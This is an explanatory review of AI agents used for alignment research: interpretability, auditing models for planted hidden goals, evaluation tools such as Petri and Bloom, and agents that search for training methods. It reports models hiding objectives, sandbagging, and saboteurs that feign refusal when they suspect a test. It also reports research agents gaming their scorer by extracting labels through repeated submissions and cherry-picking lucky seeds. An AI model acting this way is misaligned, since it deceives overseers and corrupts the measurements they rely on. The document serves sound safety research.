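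| FIND agent (2023) | GPT-4 | 4.1 rounds on average | Supply the function | 2 |
| MAIA (2024) | GPT-4V | Until it has an answer; 25 rounds at most in *AnyBottle* | Set the question and watch for bias | 2 |
| SAGE (2025) | GPT-5 | Until it accepts or rejects every explanation, or reaches a turn limit | Choose the feature | 2 |
| Activation oracle (2025) | Nobody; it runs no experiments | One call | Ask each question | 0 |
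| Circuit agent (2026) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per part | Choose the task and the circuit | 2 |
| InterpAgent (2026) | The language model in use | Up to four revisions per label | Say what to look for | 2 |

None of these systems goes above level 2, because people always decide what needs explaining. The agents may also have done better because they tested their labels, rather than because they chose each test based on the last result. The one-pass labels in the SAGE comparison were written without any tests. A script could have tested the "n't" label just as well by running the feature on every English contraction. When Haklay and colleagues gave the one-pass version a set of experimental results too, the agent had no clear advantage. A better comparison would give the agent and the script the same number of experiments on features that nobody has described in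 print.

Finding the right features among thousands seems to require only scale. To find features for Spanish, for example, InterpAgent statistically compares every feature's activations on Spanish prompts with those on other prompts and keeps the features that clearly differ. A language model then screens these candidates. The whole search could run as a fixed pipeline.

Choosing each test based on earlier results is more useful when a result is surprising, or when a rule has an exception that nobody thought to test. A person could make these choices for a handful of features, since the agents needed only four or five rounds for each function or circuit part. But one sparse autoencoder can have 16,000 features. At 4.5 rounds per feature and two minutes per decision, a person would need 2,400 hours, or about 60 working weeks. It takes less work to label all the features with a fixed pipeline,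 test every label automatically, and use agents or people only for the important features whose labels fail. This works as long as people know which parts of the model they want to explain, but an investigator agent looking for a hidden goal also has to decide where to look.

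## Auditing a model for hidden goals

If an audit finds no hidden goal, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers can tell these apart in auditing games, where one team trains a model with a concealed objective or quirk and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. The first team knows the answer, so it can score every attempt.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams of people audit the same model. The model exploited flaws in its reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like and supplies the reward during training. Training also taught it to hide this objective. According to Boyer's reading-group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the model had 53 biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and not telling people to see a doctor. These biases came from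 fake research documents in its training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. An auditor's access to the model can decide the outcome. The paper also mentions a game in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. They couldn't do it with black-box access, which let them see only what went into a model and what came out.

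Four attempts is a small sample, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Researchers can run an agent on the same game as many times as they like, because each run starts without knowledge of the answer.

### Three auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic tried this. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents for different auditing jobs.

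The investigator plays the game that the human teams played. It can chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by questioning the target. The investigator solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When another agent combined the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic also used this game to develop the investigator, so the investigator may do worse on other models.

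The evaluation builder takes a person's written description of a behaviour, then designs, codes and runs a test for it and analyses the results. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Boyer reports that it failed on three of the ten behaviours: self-promotion, sandbagging on research, and hard-coding tests (writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem). Being able to try out questions on the target model helped it only a little, so a model that designs the whole test in one answer, with a script to run it, might do nearly as well.

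The red-teaming agent tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. Each conversation begins with a seed instruction, a short idea for what to try. The agent can write the target's instructions and the opening words of the target's replies, go back and try a different message, and invent tools for the target to use. Boyer describes 510 conversations, two for each of 255 seeds, from which a filter kept the 60 most concerning. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts. The agent adapts within a conversation, but the range of things it tries comes from the list of seeds, which people can write in advance.

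### One audit, decision by decision

Anthropic published a log of one investigator run on the model with 53 biases. The run took about 780 turns, counting each agent message or tool use as a turn. This table shows the main decisions.

| Turns | What the agent decided to do | Does it depend on earlier findings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–20 | Start with ordinary conversation | No |
| 21–100 | Test many subjects and list odd behaviours | Partly. The subjects could come from a list, but the follow-up questions could not |
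| 30 | Adopt a first hypothesis, that training had given the model a commercial bias | Yes |
| 126 | Search the training data for the biases it had seen | Yes. It needed the biases as search terms |
| 132 | Switch to a new hypothesis, that the model had learned from documents about a fictional study | Yes |
| 443–530 | Try raw text prompts and force the model's opening words | No. These are standard techniques |
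| 606 | Search the training data again, by meaning, and find over 25 more behaviours | Mostly |
| 658–780 | Go through all the major fields of knowledge, then stop | No, except for when to stop |

The agent's most important decision was to run the search at turn 126, which turned up a fictional Oxford study of reward models. Six turns later, the agent had an explanation close to the right one. The search depended on earlier findings, but a person could have made that single decision after reading the agent's list of odd behaviours. A script could also search the training data for each behaviour on the list.

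The agent then continued for almost 650 turns. It found more of the fake studies and more biases, but its explanation got worse. When it saw the same habits in conversations about beekeeping and sewing, it reasoned that no study of reward models would cover these subjects. It concluded with 95% confidence that the training data contained coordinated fabrications across many fields. A simpler explanation is that habits the model learned in some subjects had spread to others. The model had 53 planted biases, but the agent's final report listed 139 behaviours, including "fun facts" in serious contexts and giving several examples where one would do.

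### One long run or many separate ones

Persistence therefore had a cost in this run, and the investigator's habit of fixating on early ideas suggests that the problem is more general. A new run doesn't inherit the last one's mistakes. Boyer's notes say that the agent that combined findings started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten reports is right is:

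$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 0.75$$

The combining agent succeeded only 42% of the time. In many of the games it lost, it probably had a correct report and failed to recognise it. A person could instead read the ten reports and check each explanation against the training data, which is easier than finding the explanation.

The runs that Anthropic pooled lasted three to eight hours, according to Boyer. But in the run above, the agent reached its best explanation about 17% of the way through, or 30 to 80 minutes in if all turns took equally long, so shorter runs might have been enough. The rise from 13% to 42% can't settle this, because ten runs also use about ten times as much computing as one. A fair test would compare ten short runs with a single run with the same total computing budget.

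Repeating an audit only helps if a single run has some chance of success. In AuditBench, an agent that could only chat found one planted behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. It found another, opposition to AI regulation, in only one of 16 runs on one version of the model. At that rate, the chance of finding it at least once in ten runs is about 48%. If an agent never creates the situation that triggers a behaviour, more runs of the same agent won't help. A chat-only version of the July 2025 investigator had 50 runs at each of ten behaviours, and Boyer reports that it still failed to identify hard-coded tests and research sandbagging.

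In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit that relies on many separate conversations and a human reviewer. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models for comparison. Petri, an automated red-teaming agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. The researcher who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

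The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained evidence against the other two, and their individual scores almost always reflected it, but summarising thousands of transcripts obscured it. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, almost the same as a harmless model's. The human auditor did better by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A script can sort transcripts by score, so fixing this failure didn't require a more autonomous agent.

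### Which tools helped

AuditBench allows a much larger comparison because it has 56 target models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from 40,000 fake documents describing it. In each pair, one model got weaker training against confessing and the other got stronger training, which also penalised past confessions.

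The investigator in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and most set-ups gave it one more tool. It kept a research log and a list of possible behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to submit ten guesses, and a second model checked whether any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

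| Added tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches: the target continues pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches: the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches: the target must start its reply with given words | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, with the agent writing each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations with the target | 30.9% |
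| Honesty steering: changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were small fixed pipelines. In each, the agent could give a hint, another model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, and a script ran them all. The same techniques didn't help when the agent had to write the inputs itself, partly because it rarely used them. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many inputs automatically rather than from the agent's persistence. A stronger agent might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow.

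Other tools made the agent worse by distracting it. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it went on to test ideas from the summaries. Under honesty steering, target models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these nonexistent faults.

Interpretability tools gave mixed results. On the document-trained model with weaker training against confessing, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoder features, up from 1 without them. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with either batch prefilling or batch text completion, neither of which requires access to the model's internals. On models with the stronger training, interpretability tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

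The agent did need to adapt when a tool gave it only a clue. One target praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. Batch user sampling made the target write messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. This follow-up was short, and a person who read the sampled messages could have thought of the same comparison.

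Auditing for some behaviours may eventually take less investigation. An April 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. If these reports prove reliable, an audit could start by asking the model a single question, although someone would still have to check the answer.

This table compares the systems on the 0 to 4 scale.

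| System | Length of a run | Human checkpoint | Level used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator (2025) | 3–8 hours; about 780 turns in the published log | None during the run | 3 |
| Pooled investigators (2025) | Ten reports, then another agent | None before the final answer | 3 |
| Evaluation builder (2025) | One complete test | A person describes the behaviour beforehand | 3 |
| Red-teaming agent (2025) | One conversation per attempt, 510 in total | A person reviews the most concerning transcripts | 2 |
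| Saboteur audit (2026) | About 2,100 separate transcripts | A person reviews the results for up to two hours | 2 |
| AuditBench agent (2026) | 25,000 tokens, then ten guesses | None | 2 |

The investigator is at level 3 because it chose its own methods and decided when to stop. The AuditBench agent also chose its next step, but the researchers fixed its budget. These results suggest that level 2 is usually enough for planted behaviours if scripts supply the variety and a person reads the strongest evidence.

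### Are planted goals too easy to find?

All these success rates are for goals that researchers planted, and goals that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing evidence from Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while a goal that emerged gradually might be more spread out.

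Their own results support the objection. Batch text completion found 82.6% to 86.6% of the behaviours in models trained on fake documents, probably because it gets a model to reproduce such documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The July 2025 investigator also benefited from fake documents, since it could search the training data and find the fictional study. A goal that developed over many rewarded tasks might have no document describing it.

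One reply is that researchers know what an audit should find only when the goal was planted, so without planted goals they can't measure how much an audit misses. It also helps to plant goals in different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models with many kinds of training, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble most. This helps guard against tools that work on only one type of planted goal, but it still doesn't test them on goals that weren't planted.

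Anthropic says that its investigator and red-teaming agents also found notable behaviours in models it had not altered for an auditing game, including Claude 4. These findings show that the agents can discover behaviours nobody planted, but not what share of such behaviours the agents find. According to Boyer, the investigator missed subtler behaviours in production models, such as blackmail.

Artificial targets can also be harder to audit than real ones. In the saboteur game, even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which helped hide two of the saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. Even so, one saboteur's written reasoning included the possibilities that a request was a test and that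 refusing might earn it more freedom for later sabotage. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

If real hidden goals leave fewer traces than those in auditing games, batches of prompts and searches of the training data will find less, and audits will depend more on forming the right hypothesis from scattered clues. Auditing games may therefore understate how much adaptive investigation a real audit needs, whether an agent or a person does it. The AuditBench agents were weak at forming such hypotheses. One target grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy even though Petri's summaries described it directly.

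## Designing evaluations and searching for bad behaviour

Unlike an audit of a single model, an evaluation tests for one behaviour, and developers can run it on many models and repeat it when a new one comes out. Designing an evaluation takes six steps. This table uses the example of a developer who wants a model not to encourage users' delusions, and its levels show how much autonomy AI usually has in each step.

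| Step | Example | Who does it today | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say what property is wanted | The model doesn't encourage delusions | People; a model can point out ambiguities | 0 |
| Choose a measurable stand-in | How often the model supports the plans of a simulated user who is losing touch with reality | People, sometimes with a model's suggestions | 0 |
| Write test cases | 50 users with different delusions | People supply ideas; models turn them into scenarios | 1 |
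| Run them | A five-turn conversation with each user | A script for single questions, an agent for conversations | 1 or 2 |
| Grade the answers | A score from 1 to 10 | A judge model; people read a sample | 1 |
| Check that the test measures the property | See whether a model that discourages every unusual plan also passes | People, using comparisons that a script can run | 0 or 1 |

Even stating the property to be tested is difficult. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries in which principles from models' written guidelines conflict. They found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the guidelines. When a guideline supports opposite responses, no test can show whether a model follows it.

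Models have written test cases since at least 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes a pipeline in which one model writes questions, a chatbot answers them, and a classifier picks out the bad answers. The pipeline found tens of thousands of failures, including offensive replies. This is level 1, and it works well when one question is enough to bring out the behaviour.

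### Petri: probing through conversation

Some behaviour appears only over several turns. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how Petri, the tool behind the saboteur audit, looks for it with three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. Each run starts from a seed instruction. One seed tells the auditor to play a user near the start of a manic episode and try to get the target to support the user's destructive plans. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows this example through a run:

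1. The auditor writes the target's instructions and an opening message. The user has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings tonight and drive to Nevada.
2. The target replies. It sees only the conversation and the tools that the auditor has set up. If it uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
3. The auditor reads the reply and decides what to do next. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll the conversation back and ask about a spontaneous road trip without mentioning the savings. The target has no memory of the first attempt, but the auditor does.
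4. The run ends when the auditor stops it or reaches a turn limit.
5. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of qualities, such as sycophancy, and cites messages as evidence. It also scores the audit itself, including how realistic the scenario was.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores per target. The tool brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with harmful requests. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because a model's average depends on how many of the seeds are designed to provoke the behaviour.

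*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Petri 3.0 in May 2026 and transferred the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Researchers can now modify the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

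### Bloom: measuring one behaviour

Petri can show that a model sometimes encourages delusions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that measures how often a model does something like this, in four fixed stages. First, a model works out what to look for from a researcher's description and any example transcripts. It then writes detailed scenarios. Next, an agent plays the user and simulates any tools, without rolling conversations back. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a second model, the meta-judge, reports on the whole set. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

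To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues planted ten behaviours in models by giving them special instructions. They ran 50 conversations with each of these models and 50 with the ordinary version. Bloom clearly distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

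Anthropic's evaluation builder had more freedom to design each test, but it failed on three of the same ten behaviours. One was self-promotion, perhaps for the same reason. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but there is no sign that fixing the order of the stages made Bloom worse. Bloom is now part of Petri 3.0.

Gupta and colleagues also graded 40 transcripts by hand. The scores from their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The agreement is good, but the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each. Anyone who uses Bloom on a new behaviour should grade their own sample.

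### Searching over kinds of question

With Petri and Bloom, a person has to think of the scenario or behaviour first, but ordinary questions can also trigger failures that nobody expected. Suppose one question in 100,000 is of a kind that makes a model give a bad answer 30% of the time. With ten million questions a day, users would get about 30 bad answers daily, but a fixed test of 1,000 random questions would have only a 1% chance of including any question of that kind. Searching for individual prompts that cause failures can find them, but they tend to have peculiar wordings that no user would type.

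Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search over categories of questions instead. One category covers requests for a list of prison survival tools with brief descriptions. A model writes varied, realistic questions that fit the category, and the target answers them. A reward model then scores how badly each answer breaks a principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. A filter gives the lowest score to questions that openly ask for a violation. With $k$ questions $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, the score of category $c$ can be the average:

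$$R(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_i)$$

In the paper's example, three questions about Wi-Fi login problems score 0.3, 6.4 and 5.8, so the category's average score is 4.2. The low-scoring answer suggests asking airport staff, while the other two explain how to break into a network.

Rahn and colleagues search for high-scoring categories in two ways. The first trains the model that proposes categories, using the category scores as rewards. The second keeps a pool of the worst-scoring exchanges and prompts a strong model to identify a category that their questions share. This method then tests new questions from that category, from broader versions of it, and from random categories, and updates the pool. In their tests across seven models and 12 principles, both methods beat random sampling. The pool method tended to improve faster, especially when the researchers allowed few questions.

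The searches found failures that would be hard to guess. For example, when users asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Chinese for a long-range timeline of future technology, it often predicted that AI would rule humanity. The searches are at level 1, because fixed rules determine what happens in each round. Their main weakness is that they will also find any mistakes in the reward model, so people still need to read the answers.

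### How much autonomy each step needs

An AI can write test cases and hold conversations in short runs that researchers can restart. Petri gives each seed to a separate auditor, so researchers can discard a bad run and try again. The auditor needs to adapt to the target's replies, but only for one conversation, so level 2 with a turn limit is enough.

Some behaviours can be tested without a conversation. Gupta and colleagues tested self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work when it should judge neutrally. The elicitation rate tended to drop after the first turn, because the model had a chance to reconsider, and a more forceful evaluator didn't help. A script that asks single questions would suit this test better than an agent. Tests for sabotage usually need many turns, because the model has to do a long task in which it could cause harm.

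In other cases, an agent is convenient but not necessary. Anthropic used Petri to test whether models rely on their written reasoning, with seeds that specified every action the auditor should take. An ordinary script had already run the same test, but it took more than an afternoon to build, while recreating the test in Petri took about 15 minutes.

Good seeds still depended heavily on people. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a process that still begins with people brainstorming, drawing on real incidents, other research and colleagues. Newer models may be better at inventing scenarios, but a researcher can get ideas from a model in a single answer, without needing an agent.

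When nobody can measure a property directly, researchers have to choose a stand-in to measure instead. This choice is a fuzzy judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues count it among the most important tasks that are hard to supervise. An agent that works for a week can collect many more scores on a stand-in, but those scores don't show how closely the stand-in matches the property. A more capable model might suggest a better stand-in, but it wouldn't need to work autonomously to do that.

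Experiments can expose a bad stand-in, though. Anthropic's researchers used Petri to study when models report wrongdoing to outsiders. They placed models in fictional companies and hid evidence of misconduct among the files. After reading transcripts, they designed follow-up tests, including one in which a company dumped clean water into the ocean, which the files described as harmless. Some models still tried to report it, so the original test was partly measuring how models respond to a story that sounds like a scandal. An agent could have run these follow-up tests too. But such tests can only reveal particular faults, and a person has to decide whether the stand-in is good enough despite any faults nobody has found.

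An agent that chooses its own stand-in can also do more damage. Bowkis and colleagues warn that flaws in the stand-in may be harder to spot than flaws in one a human chose, and that they carry over into all later research that tries to improve the score.

### Similar scenarios and unreliable judges

A large set of test cases may contain few different ideas. Bloom has a diversity setting, and at 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct ones with four variations each. If the five versions of a scenario usually get similar scores, the 50 conversations provide much less evidence than 50 different ones would. With a correlation of 0.8 between versions, the effective sample size is:

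$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{50}{1 + (5-1)\times 0.8} \approx 12$$

Repetition is fairly easy to detect. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the meta-judge's diversity ratings rose and fell with the setting, and a person can skim a list of scenarios in minutes. A missing kind of scenario is harder to notice.

The agent that runs the conversations can miss behaviours too. One planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The model with this behaviour scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when other agents ran the conversations, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. A developer who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was barely present.

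A judge from the same model family as the generator may miss the same things. Bowkis and colleagues point out that shared weights and training data make errors more correlated, so adding more copies of a model as judges helps little. A judge can also make the same mistake each time it grades a transcript, so consistent scores aren't necessarily correct. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when it graded a transcript five times. Petri's judges were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between two gradings of the same transcripts.

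Comparing judges from different developers can reveal some biases. In Anthropic's trial, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other companies' models. Comparison won't reveal a fault that all the judges overlook, so someone has to read transcripts. They should include some with low scores, because a fault the judge missed won't raise a transcript's score.

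### When the tested model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and so look safer than it is. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it learns what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, but when an agent does, a script could catch it by searching for revealing names.

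Other clues are harder to catch. Anthropic compared messages from Petri's auditors with messages from real users. The auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some scenarios contained dates from 2024, which a model trained on later data could recognise as out of date. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can recognise an author from subtle features of the text that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

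Anthropic tried to remove such clues in Petri 2.0. A second model checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. People also rewrote the seeds to add realistic detail. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced recognition of tests by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the checking model alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. A 47.3% reduction would lower a rate of 20% to about 10.5%, so much of the problem remains. The figures also count only cases where the model states that it is in a test, and a model might notice without mentioning it.

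Greater realism made some results harder to interpret. The researchers placed opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation, among ordinary material, to make them less obvious. Some models missed them, so a lower score could mean either that a model behaved well or that it didn't notice the opportunity. Someone has to read the transcript to tell which.

A newer add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software it works with in real use. Meridian Labs explains that the target then gets its real instructions and tools, so the auditor has less to invent. Dish can't remove clues that the target is being tested when they are part of the task itself. To test whether a model would switch off a monitoring system, for example, researchers have to give it one it can switch off, and that may be enough to make it suspicious.

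## Engineering and the search for better training methods

Once a benchmark can measure a trait such as sycophancy, the next task is to find training that improves the score without damaging the rest of the model. Most ideas for such training fail, and the surest way to check one is to train a model with it and test the result. Researchers have given agents more autonomy in this work than in any other part of alignment research because a program can score each attempt.

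### A3: choosing data and settings

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, present a system that starts from one example of bad behaviour and tries to train the behaviour out of a model. It first collects training examples:

1. A language model reads the example and forms a hypothesis about what kind of question brings out the behaviour.
2. Bloom, the evaluation tool, writes 20 questions of this kind. The system also produces 20 harmless versions, so that the target model doesn't learn to refuse everything that looks similar.
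3. An agent reads how often the target has failed on each kind of question so far. It then proposes new kinds, each of which differs from an old one in at most two ways.

Ten rounds of this produce 50 to 60 kinds of question. A second agent then fine-tunes the target on these examples, mixed with ordinary training data. It chooses the mix and the training settings, such as the learning rate, then looks at the results and tries again, 30 times in all. The goal is for the target to fail on fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, lose no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and raise as few false alarms as possible on harmless questions.

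A3 writes its own test questions, so outside benchmarks are better evidence that it works. On one such benchmark for sycophancy, where lower is better, A3 reduced a small Qwen model's score from 68% to 42%, and the model's general knowledge hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried methods that don't adapt. In one, they had Bloom generate ten times as many questions as needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst answers, corrected those answers and trained the model on them once. On jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one prompt, the resulting model still failed 19% of the time on familiar kinds of question and 12.7% of the time on new kinds, missing the 5% target. Zhang and colleagues think A3 did better because it chose new questions based on earlier failures and kept adjusting the mix.

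The other method used random mixes of the same data with hyperparameters hand-tuned for Qwen. On a Llama model, these settings cut the score on a general knowledge benchmark from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by filling 85% of the training mix with ordinary data, but it reduced sycophancy only slightly.

The settings clearly need adjusting for each model, but this doesn't require an agent. Engineers have long used scripts that try many combinations of hyperparameters and keep the best. A fairer test of A3 would compare it with such a script, given the same 30 training runs. A3 is at level 2 because people set its stages and budget.

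### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To study this problem, researchers use a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. If the stronger model merely copies the weak model, it learns the mistakes too.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find training methods that avoid this. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

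$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $s$ is the accuracy of the student trained with the teacher's help, and $c$ is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If $w$ is 60%, $s$ is 75% and $c$ is 80%, the PGR is 0.75, and it would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, or about 800 agent-hours in total, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents' work cost roughly $18,000. They could share findings and code, and they sent their predictions to a remote program that returned only a score.

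The agents had far more time to search. Two people working eight hours a day put in 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many times as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may reflect luck on that test set. Still, the gap is too large for luck to explain all of it, and some of the successful methods are simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate.

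The researchers varied how much direction the agents got. When each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools, the team improved faster and ended with a higher score. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports that even the agents without suggestions scored almost three times as high as the human-tuned methods.

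More detailed direction led to worse results. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow, in which each proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, ran a full experiment and analysed it, did worse than agents with no workflow, which often tested an idea using little compute before running full training. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also worked much worse, because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice. These findings come from development runs. Wen and colleagues give no figures for them and say they did not validate them at full scale.

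### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents could neither edit the scoring program nor read the correct labels. They still found four ways to cheat:

- They found patterns in the data that gave the answers away. In a maths version of the task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher altogether.
- They trained the same method again and again with different random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
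- They extracted correct labels from the scorer. When there are only two possible labels, an agent can change one prediction and resubmit. If the score goes up, the new label is right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.
- In a coding version, the student had to judge whether programs were correct. The agents wrote tests and ran the programs instead.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated anyway. Testing on data from a different source, a common way to expose shortcuts, did not expose these because they also worked on the new maths and coding data. Anthropic says the team detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

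Even legitimate methods didn't always work on other tasks or models. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to maths and coding, changing only the hyperparameters. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents started with.

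### Reducing ten alignment failures

A method is less likely to depend on one dataset if it has to do well on several. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues built this into the score. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, each with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed, and then took the geometric mean. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third:

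$$(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.4$$

The ordinary average would be 57%. If the method fails to improve one benchmark at all, its overall score is zero.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of past research and the current leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before getting any results from it. A monitoring model read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. After training, a separate program scored the trained model on questions the agent could not see.

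The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which here means exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further tests kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri audits of one, three and five turns, they scored better than the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and audit length.

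Using several benchmarks was essential. When one team of agents had to raise only a single score for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%).

The fixes for all ten failures lowered the models' scores for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Anthropic nevertheless says in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. The methods passed the capability check because it uses too few questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

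In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the agent and wrote training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. These figures cover only the ten failures and rely on Petri's scores, so they don't show that the resulting model is about as safe as the released one.

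### What the human comparison shows

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people experienced in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The people had up to eight hours to write each proposal but could not test or revise it. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and reported the best, which also favours methods that scored well by luck. The headline numbers exaggerate the difference further. Anthropic's summary reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 85% averages the best result from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

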